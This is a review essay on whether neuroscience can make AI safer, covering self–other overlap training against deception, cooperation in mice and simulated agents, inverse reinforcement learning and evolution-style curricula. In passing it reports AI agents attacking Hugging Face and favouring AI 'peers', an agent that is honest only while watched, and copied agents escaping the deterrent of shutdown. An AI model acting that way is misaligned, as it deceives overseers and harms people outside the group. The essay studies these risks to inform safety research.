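An agent must distinguish itself from others to do almost anything useful. A robot asked for coffee should bring it to the person who asked, not make one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues therefore aim to remove only those differences between representations of self and other that support deception. To check that their models could still tell themselves from others, they told each model that Bob had seen an object in one place and the model had seen it in another, then asked where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every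 time after training, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%.

That is reassuring about beliefs, but it doesn't test whether a model can keep its goals separate from someone else's. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, found that models can fail at this even when they handle facts perfectly. Xu gave two copies of a language model private instructions for choosing a delivery plan, for example telling one to prefer speed and the other reliability. Xu then let the second copy read the first one's key-value cache, its internal record of the text it has processed, as if it were part of its own.

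The second copy correctly reported a surcharge that only the first copy's instructions mentioned. But when Xu asked the second copy which priority it had been assigned, it gave the first copy's priority about half the time, in both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. It never made this mistake without the link, or when the first copy sent a signed text message instead. Placing the shared cache before the model's own context, rather than at the same positions, reduced the error rate to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama.

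Xu's error rates don't apply to overlap training, which is quite a different method. But they show that a general ability test such as MT-Bench could miss this kind of confusion. For example, an assistant negotiating for one customer could adopt the other side's priorities and still get every fact right.

### Does overlap produce concern?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that empathy arises by default in brains like ours. The brain can't experience the reward for every situation, so it learns to predict rewards by generalising from similar ones. "I am being hugged" and "my friend is being hugged" probably have similar representations, so the brain should assign some of the value of the first to the second. On this view, empathy didn't have to evolve separately, though evolution did adjust it, for example by weakening it towards rivals.

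Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would quickly remove the spillover. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta until they taste it. Adults don't like one because they like the other. Similarly, someone who enjoys tofu soon learns that they taste nothing when a friend eats it.

Suppose that watching Ahmed eat starts with a value of 2 because of the similarity, but brings no reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction-error rule lowers that value to about 0.2 after ten meals. The two situations can still activate many of the same neurons, since both involve tofu, but the shared activity no longer gives watching Ahmed eat much value.

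Some spillover seems to last, since people often tense up when they see someone else about to be punched. Byrnes thinks this persists because tensing up needlessly does so little harm. If a movement at the edge of vision comes before a blow only 2% of the time, being ready for that one blow is worth tensing up needlessly 49 times. The same reasoning might explain why rats freeze when a neighbour gets a shock, as the neighbour's pain is a good warning that they could be next.

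One reader suggested that ordinary experience could preserve empathy without any special circuit. Children depend on other people, and people usually benefit from being nice, so the brain may keep predicting good results from it. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits once their circumstances change, and that teenagers often care little about their parents' happiness even while they still depend on them. His answer works against the idea that empathy persists as a childhood habit, but it is less convincing about adults, who usually still benefit from being nice. But a motive that depends on this benefit would fail in a powerful AI that no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

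People can also understand another's suffering and enjoy it. Another reader described winning a strategy game with a sudden comeback, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay and laughing. A more accurate picture of the opponent's feelings would presumably not have spoiled the fun. Overlap alone therefore can't be enough, because something else has to determine whether another's pain feels bad or good. Byrnes's proposed circuit for compassion and spite is one candidate. He accepts that overlapping representations exist and thinks they may play a part.

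This argument applies differently to different AI systems. A language model whose weights stay fixed after overlap training can't unlearn the overlap during use, although further training might remove it. The blue agent kept learning while it could still earn a reward for deception, and the overlap loss worked against that reward throughout. Carauleanu and colleagues didn't report what happens if training continues with the reward for deception but without the overlap loss.

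## Cooperation in mice and in artificial agents

Overlap training changes a model's internal activity in the hope of improving its behaviour. Researchers in Weizhe Hong's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), instead rewarded pairs of mice and pairs of simulated agents for acting together, then examined the neural activity that developed.

### A task that takes two mice

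In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put two thirsty mice side by side with a transparent, perforated divider between them. Each mouse had a port to poke with its nose at one end and a water spout at the other. The mice first learned separately that a poke brings water. Then both had to poke within a set time of each other, or neither could drink. The limit shrank from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then to 0.75 over 30 daily sessions.

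Of the 38 pairs, 76% learned to coordinate more often than expected by chance. Coordination fell to chance when an opaque divider hid the partner, so the mice were not just poking at regular intervals. It was also no better than chance in mice that each got water for their own pokes, regardless of what the other did.

Successful pairs relied on a few behaviours that became more common with training. A mouse went to its partner's side of the chamber, or waited near the port until the partner arrived. The two also put their noses together at the divider just before poking, and did this 159% more by the end of training. At first they faced each other directly, but later they stood at an angle, half turned towards the ports.

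Jiang and colleagues recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, where other researchers had found rat neurons that respond to both an animal's own pain and another's. Some neurons were active during successful pokes and others during misses. Some tracked the mouse's own distance from its port, and others tracked the partner's. The opaque divider reduced the share of partner-tracking neurons by 76%, but the share of self-tracking neurons by only 23%. Mice with a larger share of partner-tracking neurons cooperated better, although this explained only about 18% of the variation between mice. The share of self-tracking neurons was unrelated to cooperation.

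When the researchers silenced the region with a drug, the mice succeeded less often and spent less time waiting, approaching and touching noses. They remained as interested in other mice as before, so they had not simply become less sociable. In another test, silencing the region with light for one second reduced success if it came just before the poke, but had no effect on later trials if it came afterwards. So the region contributes to coordination. However, the silencing affected neurons of all kinds, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the role of any particular signal remains untested.

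### Agents that learned to wait

The artificial version took place on a grid of 8 by 8 squares, divided down the middle. Each agent was a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, with 256 units. It received its own position, its partner's position and the locations of the ports, which moved after every success. The agents had to poke within two steps of each other, and each learned separately from this reward:

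$$R = 4N_{\text{correct}} - 0.5N_{\text{miss}} - 0.1N_{\text{steps}}$$

Suppose an agent could reach its port five steps before its partner. If it poked immediately, it would receive a penalty of 0.5 and no reward. If it waited three steps, the two pokes would be close enough together, and it would receive a penalty of 0.3 and a reward of 4. Waiting is therefore much better, provided the agent can tell how far away its partner is.

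The agents learned to wait by standing still or stepping back when their partner was behind. They did not learn to approach each other or make nose contact as the mice did, and they didn't need to because they always knew where their partner was. When the researchers removed that information, successes fell sharply, and agents that trained without it never learned to cooperate.

Information about the partner accounted for more of the activity in these networks than in those of agents trained to poke alone. Some units, called "hold" units here, were most active when the agent was near its port and its partner was far away, when it should wait. Others, called "proceed" units, were most active when both were close, when it should go ahead. Disabling the "proceed" units cut the total number of pokes by 73%. Disabling the "hold" units barely changed that number but caused more misses. Disabling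 the same number of random units had little effect.

These experiments give a more detailed account of the agents than anyone has of the mice. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the mouse cortex, successes fell but misses and total pokes did not change significantly. This pattern matches neither result in the agents.

### Activity shared between two brains

In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social behaviour, while two mice interacted freely without having to cooperate. They divided each mouse's neural activity into a shared subspace, which rises and falls with activity in the other mouse, and a unique subspace, which does not.

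Suppose each mouse has one neuron that fires during fights and another that fires when it grooms itself. The fight neurons in the two brains will be active at the same times, so they belong to the shared subspace. The grooming neurons will be active at unrelated times, so they belong to the unique one. Real neurons respond to mixtures of things, so the researchers looked for weighted combinations of neurons:

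$$\max_{w_1,\,w_2}\ \text{cov}(X_1 w_1,\ X_2 w_2), \qquad \lVert w_1\rVert = \lVert w_2\rVert = 1$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the recordings from the two mice, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights on their neurons. The best pair of combinations is the first shared dimension. The method then finds further dimensions at right angles to it and keeps those that are more strongly related than expected by chance. Together, these dimensions form the shared subspace. Activity in the two brains is related because both mice are responding to the same encounter, not because a signal passes directly between them. The shared subspace differs from self–other overlap, which compares two representations inside one brain or network.

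About 30% of the activity of inhibitory neurons was shared between the mice, compared with about 5% for excitatory neurons. When a barrier separated the mice, there were no shared dimensions. Matching movements explained only part of the shared activity, which also reflected things the partner did that the mouse itself did not.

The shared subspace was larger in pairs that fought more. Attack was one of the behaviours most closely tied to the first shared dimension, perhaps because fighting mice pay close attention to each other. So shared activity is a sign that animals are involved with each other, sometimes in a hostile way.

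Zhang and colleagues then trained pairs of artificial agents. One agent, the explorer, earned reward for visiting new squares, and the other, the chaser, earned reward for colliding with the explorer. These pairs developed shared dimensions. Control agents that earned no reward for colliding developed almost none, even when they could see each other.

The researchers next removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's activity before it chose each move, which nobody can yet do in a mouse. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of other activity had no significant effect. But the shared dimensions also carry much of the chaser's information about the explorer, so the chaser may have done worse because it lost track of its target. The experiment therefore can't show that the match between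 the two networks has any effect by itself.

### What the resemblance shows

In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, Hong concludes that brains and machines share "fundamental computational principles underlying cooperation". That is plausible, but some of the resemblance was inevitable. A mouse or an artificial agent that earns reward only by poking when its partner does must represent where its partner is. Specialised "hold" and "proceed" units were less predictable, though the researchers found them by searching for units that fitted those descriptions.

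Other simulations support the same conclusion. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), agents that learned to predict one another's sensory states developed units that tracked a partner's location. The paper argues that circuits for social navigation may result from learning to predict rather than from a separate adaptation. *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025) reports that simulated fish also developed shared dimensions, and had more of them when they were close enough to interact.

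This result complicates the case for copying brain circuits into AI. Jiang's agents developed a mechanism similar to the one in mice because the task rewarded it, not because anyone built it in. An engineer who wanted agents to coordinate could therefore have written the reward without studying mice. The resemblance does support the idea that a useful mechanism can work in both brains and machines, but it also suggests that training will often produce the mechanism even if no one copies it from the brain.

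The choice of task strongly affects what agents learn. The chaser and the nose-poking agents were the same kind of network, with the same number of units and the same learning algorithm, but the chaser learned to hunt its partner while the nose-poking agents learned to wait for theirs.

*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that covers the nose-poking experiments, offers some evidence on the other side. It gave new artificial agents two attention mechanisms and a view of the world centred on themselves, because the brain appears to process information about self and partner separately. One mechanism came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings, and these agents coped better with new social situations than agents with a single mechanism or a standard vision network. Advocates of copying brains hope for this kind of gain under distribution shift. But language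 models already use many attention mechanisms in parallel, so an engineer might well have tried this design without the mouse experiments.

The argument against copying also applies mainly to what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, which includes the cingulate cortex. The mice cooperated because they were thirsty, and thirst comes from the steering subsystem. The agents' counterpart to thirst was the four points for a successful trial, which the researchers had to supply. That reward was easy to write because a computer can check whether two pokes are close together. There is no comparable check for whether an agent cares about someone, so these results don't weaken the case for studying innate drives.

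### Coordinating without caring

An agent can coordinate with a partner purely for its own reward. Concern for the partner means that the partner's welfare matters to the agent even when the agent gains nothing. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, a review of research on people and other primates, similarly treats valuing outcomes for others and predicting their behaviour as separate foundations of cooperation. Jiang's and Zhang's main results are about prediction.

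Some of Jiang's control experiments come closer to testing whether mice care about their partners. In one, a mouse could drink freely before the session while its partner stayed thirsty. The mouse that had drunk poked much less, so its partner got less water. In another, one mouse got water for every poke, but its partner got water only when the two poked together. The first mouse could have helped by waiting, with little loss to itself, yet these pairs coordinated no better than chance. These results show no sign of concern, though they don't prove indifference, since the mice may not have understood that their partners depended on them. The best cooperators also didn't sniff, groom or huddle with their cage-mates any more than other mice did.

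Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with the agents, giving one of them random rewards unrelated to poking. The pair never learned to coordinate, just as Yoshida and Man's agents never learned to share reliably without a stake in their partner's energy.

A side experiment in Zhang's study shows what agents do when their own gain hurts a partner. A red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. Both agents earn 2 points if each takes two coins of its own colour, but end up with 0 if each takes one of each colour. Agents trained in the ordinary way take every coin they can reach.

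An agent that gave its partner's reward a weight of $w$ would value taking the partner's coin at $1 - 2w$, so it would leave the coin alone if $w$ were above one half. Engineers can also get cooperation without any such concern. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) adds a bonus for returning favours:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = B \times I$$

$B$ is positive if the partner has helped the agent so far and negative if it has done harm, and $I$ is the effect of the agent's present action on the partner. The agent earns a bonus for helping a helpful partner, but also for hurting a harmful one. An agent with this reward may cooperate well with partners that can repay it, but it has no reason to help someone who can't. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) still treats cooperation among self-interested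 agents as a fundamental challenge.

In animals, working together may encourage something closer to concern. Kietzman, Cauchon and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation recruits corticolimbic projections and induces synaptic change in rats*, trained rats to act jointly for a reward. A single 90-minute session increased the density of connections in the amygdala and insula a day later. The rats then responded more to a distressed rat, and those that had cooperated more showed a stronger response. This correlation might arise because some rats are more sociable to begin with, and responding to a distressed rat does not necessarily mean helping it.

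If the effect is real, practice at cooperation could be useful in training AI, but rats already have social drives that the experience may strengthen. Jiang's agents had no reward that depended on a partner's distress, so there is little reason to expect the same change in them. *Dissecting the Neurocognitive Architecture of Joint Action*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes another project that compares cooperating mice with trained agents, again using joint rewards.

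### Cooperation against people

Agents that coordinate well can also do more harm together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Talking to one another seems to make language models more cooperative. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier finding that such agents contributed much more readily to a common pool after several rounds of free discussion. Cooperation in that game helps all the players, but people outside a cooperating group may gain nothing from it or may be its target.

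Training agents to track and wait for their partners would therefore make them better at cooperating, but it wouldn't determine who benefits. A prosocial AI would need to give weight to people who are not its partners and can't reward it, including those who want to switch it off.

Zhang's method might help overseers notice when agents are coordinating, since developers can record the internal activity of their own models. However, shared activity also developed between two opponents, the chaser and the explorer. An alarm based on shared activity would go off for rivals and harmless teamwork, not only for a coordinated attack.

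## What gets lost between a brain and an artificial learner

Researchers have tried, or at least hoped, to carry nine things from brains into machines, with very uneven results:

| Case | Evidence in brains | Algorithm | Test in an artificial system | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution towards new objects | Strong: mice that lose one group of dopamine neurons become bolder | A default level of threat that experience corrects; or extra weight on the worst outcomes (CVaR), an idea from engineering | CVaR only, mainly in small language models | Less harm in the worst answers |
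| Learned fear | Strong for the amygdala, weak for a reflex that grows with uncertainty | A reflex or penalty based on predicted harm | Simulated mazes and driving, one small robot | Less simulated pain and fewer collisions, sometimes at the cost of reward |
| Curiosity | Good: people and monkeys seek novelty | A bonus for the unfamiliar | Games, training of language models | None shown; the gains are in capability |
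| Registering uncertainty | Good for faster learning after a change, mixed for separate chemical signals | Adjustable learning rates; training on noise first | Small image classifiers | Less overconfidence than in untreated networks |
| Robust vision | Detailed recordings, though neurons are not immune to attack | A copy of early visual cortex, or training to match recorded activity | Image classifiers | Gains, mostly against weak attacks |
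| Hunger | Strong: switching on a few thousand neurons makes mice eat | Reward for getting closer to a target | Simple simulated agents | Unknown for capable agents |
| Compassion and approval | Good for social drives in mice, little for the circuit Byrnes proposes | An outline | None | Unknown |
| Self–other overlap | Shared responses to one's own pain and other people's | Training that makes the two representations more alike | Three language models from 2024 or earlier, simulated agents | Much less deception in a narrow test, for unclear reasons |
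| Cooperation | Silencing a frontal region makes mice coordinate less well | None copied; a joint reward produced similar signals | Simulated agents on grids | Better coordination, no sign of concern |

The brain mechanisms with the strongest biological evidence have had the least relevant tests in artificial agents. The risk-averse agents had no default level of threat to correct, and nobody seems to have tested a homeostatic reward in a capable agent. Most measured safety gains came from methods that engineers already had or that only loosely resemble the brain. One reason is that researchers can't directly read what a brain rewards and have to infer it from the behavior of animals and people.

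### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, which makes it hard to find out what people value this way, even though the method needs only observations.

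Suppose customers sometimes leave a £20 note on a shop counter, and the assistant, Tom, always runs after them with it. Keeping the note would be worth 20 to him. Perhaps Tom likes people to get their money back, and values this at 30. Or perhaps he is afraid of the security camera. If he has a 50% chance of getting caught when he keeps the note, and getting caught is worth −100 to him, then keeping it is worth $20 - 50 = -30$ on average, so he returns it. Tom would act the same way under either reward function, so another year of watching him would not help to choose between them.

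When the camera breaks, an honest Tom still returns the note, because 30 is more than 20, but a frightened Tom keeps it. An AI with the frightened Tom's reward function would have looked honest until the camera broke.

An experimenter could switch the camera off, and good experiments settle many questions of this kind. But nobody can test how Tom would behave if he were more powerful than everyone else, which is closer to what AI safety researchers want to know.

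Some of the ambiguity would survive any experiment. Doubling every reward leaves all the choices the same. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all, since no action is then better than another. The algorithms therefore need extra assumptions. A common one is that people choose better options more often, but not always:

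$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{R(b)/T}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the reward for option $a$, the sum runs over all the options, and $T$ measures how erratically the person chooses. If someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, their reward for tea is 1 higher than for coffee if $T = 1$, and 2 higher if $T = 2$. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell whether the person has a mild preference and chooses consistently or has a strong preference and chooses erratically.

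People's mistakes also follow patterns. A smoker who lights up every day may value smoking above health, or may want to stop and keep failing. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not, in general, distinguish between such possibilities, because some explanations that get a person's goals badly wrong are about as simple as the simplest one. Mineault and colleagues add that in practice the method works only for small sets of possible situations, under assumptions that probably don't hold for people.

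### Working backwards from dopamine

Their roadmap also suggests a short cut. Dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error, so a researcher who recorded the errors might be able to calculate the rewards. In the simplest learning rule the error $\delta$ is $r - V$, which means that

$$r = \delta + V$$

and the expectation $V$ follows from all the earlier errors.

Suppose an animal is learning to expect a drop of juice worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, its expectations before the first three drops are 0, 0.2 and 0.36, and its errors are 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Adding each expectation to its error gives the correct reward of 1 every time. But a researcher who wrongly assumed a learning rate of 0.1 would calculate expectations of 0, 0.1 and 0.18 from the same errors, and therefore rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.82, as if the animal valued the juice less with each drop.

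Dopamine recordings are hard to interpret because the responses depend on the animal's internal state and differ between groups of neurons. In the tail of the mouse striatum, dopamine reinforces avoidance, so a researcher who read it as reward would wrongly conclude that mice find threats rewarding. Adam Marblestone writes in Asterisk that even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each serving its own compartment of the region where the fly learns associations.

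Mineault and colleagues think that combining behaviour with brain recordings could rule out more explanations than either can alone, but few researchers have tried it. In principle, recordings could show whether Tom is honest or frightened, since only a frightened Tom's brain should respond differently when the camera is on. But researchers can rarely record from dopamine neurons in people. Comparing artificial networks with brain recordings, as Brain-Score does, has not identified the brain's goals either.

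### How songbirds learn what to reward

Songbirds are the best-understood case of a brain that learns part of its own reward function. A young zebra finch listens to an adult tutor, usually its father, and stores a memory of the song. It then practises thousands of times without being fed for good notes. Its brain compares each note with the remembered song, and dopamine neurons fire in a burst when the note is better than expected and pause when it is worse.

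In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues tested this by playing a distorting sound over one syllable in some of a finch's songs. The finch's dopamine neurons fired less just after a distorted syllable. When the same syllable came out undistorted, they fired more than usual, as a monkey's dopamine neurons do when it gets unexpected juice.

In a simplified version of the calculation that uses only pitch, the reward is minus the gap in hertz between the sung note and the remembered one. A bird that usually misses by 30 hertz expects a reward of −30, so a note that misses by only 10 produces an error of $-10 - (-30) = +20$. Once the bird usually misses by 10, the same note produces no error, and the bird has to sing even closer to the remembered note to get another burst.

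The comparison depends on areas of a songbird's brain that resemble our cortex, which learn the tutor's song and send their evaluation to much older reward circuits deep in the brain. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may acquire some of their rewards this way, including artistic tastes they pick up from mentors. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the error signals are sharp when a bird practises alone, but the circuits suppress them when it sings to a mate, and it performs the song it already knows.

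Marblestone reads this as support for Byrnes, because the bird seems to have something like a short-term predictor for "this matches my tutor". It does give limited support, by showing that a simple innate drive can have a learned target. The genes specify only that the bird should copy its tutor, and the tutor supplies the song. But the bird can hear both its tutor and itself, so it can measure its success directly. An agent that tried to match a mentor's kindness would have no such measure, and might learn to copy only the outward signs of kindness.

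The value of a drive to copy also depends on the tutor. Zebra finches raised by foster parents of another species learn much of that species' song.

### Repeating evolution's tasks

If the brain's drives are too hard to extract, engineers could try to make them develop again in simulated agents. Zador's proposed training sequence, modelled on evolution, would start with moving and sensing, then progress to chasing prey and escaping predators, then to cooperation, and finally to using tools.

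Mineault and colleagues call the hoped-for result "AI domestication". Dogs became good at reading people partly because domestication built on the basic social circuits they already shared with other mammals. An AI that had gone through similar stages might have comparable circuits to build on. It should also be better at balancing several goals, as a thirsty zebra does when it decides whether to risk a waterhole full of crocodiles. Engineers usually combine goals by adding them up with fixed weights, and one goal often dominates the rest.

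The second part of the proposal imitates the genome. Specifying every connection in a human brain could take as much as $10^{15}$ bits, while the genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each. The roadmap puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, but these figures give a factor of about 170,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Either way, the genome is too small to specify each connection, so it must contain general rules for wiring them. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

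In the artificial version, a small network acts as the genome and generates the connection strengths of a much larger one. Training adjusts the small network, so only patterns general enough to fit into it reach the next generation. This compression should filter out quirks such as mistaking a cow for a camel because there is sand behind it. According to Mineault and colleagues, networks made this way perform well before they have learned anything for themselves, and they generalise well. These results are encouraging for skills but provide little evidence about motives. Unlike natural selection, the method would improve each generation by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, and would pass on what each generation had learned.

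A small calculation explains why the order of tasks might matter. Imagine that reaching a good solution takes 20 choices in a row, each between left and right. Without any guidance there are $2^{20}$ possible paths, or about a million. Now add four waypoints, which divide the route into five stages of four choices each. Each stage has only $2^4 = 16$ paths, so the whole search takes at most

$$5 \times 16 = 80$$

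attempts. The waypoints represent abilities that animals evolved along the way, such as tracking a moving object before recognising what it is.

The saving depends on knowing when the agent has reached the right waypoint. Suppose that in each of the first four stages, two of the 16 paths pass the test, but only one is the path that animals took. An agent that keeps the first path that passes will stay on the animals' route through all four stages in only one of 16 tries. In the other 15, it will have passed every test in a different way and may make the alien errors that the curriculum should prevent.

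Animals also evolved to hunt, fight and deceive, and an agent that has practised these skills may retain them. Wolves have the same social circuits as dogs, so the comparison with dogs is also less reassuring than it sounds. People turned wolves into dogs over many generations by keeping and breeding the ones that suited them, while holding nearly all the power.

### Whether language models need brain-like drives

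The roadmap borrows a five-step history of intelligence from the writer Max Bennett: steering towards food, learning by trial and error, imagining outcomes, understanding other minds, and finally language. Today's leading AI has developed in almost the opposite order, with language models starting at the last step.

How much the brain's drives matter for AI therefore depends on what kind of AI becomes powerful. Byrnes expects that someone will either reverse-engineer the cortex's learning algorithm or reinvent something similar. The resulting system would learn continually from reward, as brains do, and would need a reward function from the start. Marblestone finds this plausible, but he grants in Asterisk that if large language models turn out to have enough knowledge without continual learning, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little bearing on AI safety.

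That concession applies only to Byrnes's framework. Researchers have already tried CVaR and self–other overlap on language models, and neither method requires a brain-like learner.

A middle possibility is that dangerous AI will come from a language model with additions, such as continuous learning and better control over its own plans. *My research agenda and work*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is the likeliest route. A model that kept learning on the job could drift away from the goals its developers gave it. The brain would then be relevant as an example of a learner that keeps some goals, such as hunger, through a lifetime of learning.

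Language models may already have what the social drives are supposed to provide. They have clearly absorbed human social concepts from text, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical. It is less clear when these concepts govern what a model does, and two recent publications from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, support different answers.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training models on cases resembling the test improved their scores on it but not their results in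 separate audits. We would expect these results if the models already understood good conduct and mainly had to learn that it applied to them.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) is less encouraging and says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's judgement is more general than the most striking result in *Teaching Claude Why*, which comes from a single test. The best reading is probably that training can connect a model's moral concepts to its actions, but that nobody can yet rely on this connection in new situations.

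Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, blames the order of training, and compares aligning a finished model to civilising an adult who grew up among wolves. Minai wants AI to learn values in stages, as children do, each suited to what the learner can do at the time. Lindsey's assessment fits the worry that values added late stay shallow, though the wolf comparison is a little unfair to language models, which have read far more moral advice than any child has heard. A fair test would be to train two similar models, one with lessons about values at every stage and the other with the same lessons only at the end, and compare them in situations new to both.

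If language models remain the main route, the symbol grounding problem shrinks, because developers don't need to build a distress detector into a model that can already recognise distress in a sentence. They still need that recognition to guide the model's behaviour in every context, and they have no method that does this as dependably as hunger drives an animal to eat.

### Copies, speed and power

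Even if researchers extracted the right drives and found an architecture that could use them, the drives would be working in unfamiliar conditions. Human restraint developed among beings who were roughly equal in power, depended on others as children, and grew old and died. Minai points out that advanced artificial agents would share none of this. They would have no kin in the usual sense, would age on a different timescale if at all, and could copy and modify their own minds.

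A level of reliability that is acceptable in one person may not be enough for an artificial agent that runs as many copies. Minai argues that perfect alignment is impossible, because the qualities that make an agent useful, such as autonomy and creativity, also let it deceive and disobey. Developers should therefore aim for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as we expect of a decent person or a trained dog, according to Minai. A person with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something terrible on any given day would be expected to do so about once in 27 years. Among a thousand copies of an equally reliable agent, we would expect it about every ten days. If a particular situation triggers the bad behaviour, all the copies that encounter it at the same time could fail.

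An agent that can be copied is also much harder to deter. A person who cheats a neighbour has only one body and one reputation to lose, but an agent with a backup loses little when someone shuts it down, and other copies can carry on with its plan.

Speed affects who an agent learns from. If an agent thinks 50 times as fast as a person, waiting one minute for a colleague's reply is like a person waiting 50 minutes. In Byrnes's theory, people learn to want approval from others through many small encounters. A fast agent would have most of its encounters with other AIs, so a drive for approval could easily lead it to seek theirs. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were already inclined to help their "peers", although nobody had deliberately given them a drive for approval.

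The difference in power is the hardest to study. For Tom in the shop, becoming far more powerful than everyone else would have the same effect as the camera breaking for good. Most people are probably partly the honest Tom and partly the frightened one. History provides only rough evidence about the proportions, because people who gain absolute power have usually wanted it more than most people do.

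Safe exploration also means something different for a machine. A mouse's caution protects the mouse. It evolved because reckless mice died, and the species survived those losses because there were always other mice. A machine with backups faces almost no danger to itself, so a literal copy of the mouse's caution would protect the machine, while the irreversible harm that people worry about is harm to people. A powerful agent might get only one chance to learn from such harm.

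Minai proposes making artificial agents more like biological ones in their architecture and drives, so that people and machines can understand each other. That might well make the agents easier to predict, but it wouldn't make them mortal or weak. Several of the differences Minai lists come from being software rather than from any particular design.

In Asterisk, Marblestone also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence. The roadmap offers a partial answer, that an AI may need different values from ours, but the human brain can't show whether those values would work.

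### Capability and time

Research on the brain could also make AI more dangerous. Byrnes has long hoped that researchers will understand the steering subsystem before the learning subsystem, because a recipe for the cortex's learning algorithm would let anyone build a powerful AI, while knowledge of the brain's drives would help make one safe. This order makes sense if the two kinds of knowledge have separate effects.

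In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone argues that the brain's reward functions matter more than its architecture. If evolution's reward functions explain how people learn so much from so little, copying them would give AI companies a more efficient learner as well as a kinder one. A company could also copy the drives that speed up learning and leave out compassion. Curiosity is more worrying in this respect than hunger or loneliness, because engineers already use it mainly to improve performance.

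Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* reported in November 2025 that firms were recruiting more neuroscientists to gain an edge over their competitors. Public funding was shrinking too, and a June 2025 estimate put the cuts to neuroscience grants from the US National Institutes of Health at $323 million. Neuroscientists who move to industry for these reasons may not work on safety.

For now, little of AI's progress depends on neuroscience. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte writes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work. He used citations to trace what passes between the two fields and found a growing but narrow connection. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, and much of what AI gets in return is classical concepts. The link between dopamine prediction errors and reinforcement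 learning fits Duarte's description, since it dates from the 1990s. A commentary in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section argues that citations may understate the influence, because people who moved between the fields took ideas with them.

If new neuroscience discoveries rarely reach AI, they are unlikely to make it safer or much more dangerous. The introduction to *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and neuroscience may help AI in the long term. AI safety may need the help from neuroscience to come first.

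According to the roadmap, the number of neurons that researchers can record doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and about every 1.6 years with imaging. Mineault and colleagues put the doubling time for the computing power used in AI at six to ten months. At these rates, AI computing power would grow between about 76-fold and 1,350-fold in the time electrode recordings take to double once.

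They treat this as a reason to invest now, because many of the most promising ideas need data and tools that don't exist yet. They think that with enough money, the number of neurons recorded with electrodes could double every two years, growing about 11 times over seven years instead of 2.5 times. They also propose detailed virtual animals, a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, and large recordings of animals and people behaving naturally, which standard laboratory tasks don't provide. These projects need coordinated teams, but university groups could already work on better benchmarks and on training networks with brain data.

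Part of the appeal is that better recordings would help neuroscientists and could lead to medical devices even if the safety argument failed. This is a good reason to fund neuroscience in general, but a weaker reason to spend a limited AI safety budget on it, because a project that delivers in seven years won't help with systems that arrive in three. The strongest candidates for that budget are tests that need no new recordings, such as comparing agents with and without a homeostatic reward.

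Mineault (2026) reviewed a decade of large neuroscience projects in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*. He found that new tools had succeeded but that turning discoveries into treatments was still hard. He also concluded that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology, which is a reason to be cautious about the roadmap's own timetable.

AI may shorten the wait. Mineault (2026), in *Building AI Neuroscience*, notes that a single project can occupy a young researcher for a decade, and asks whether AI agents that read papers, propose hypotheses and analyse data could make this work faster. They can probably speed up analysis, but neuroscientists disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses will help to explain how brains work (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026).

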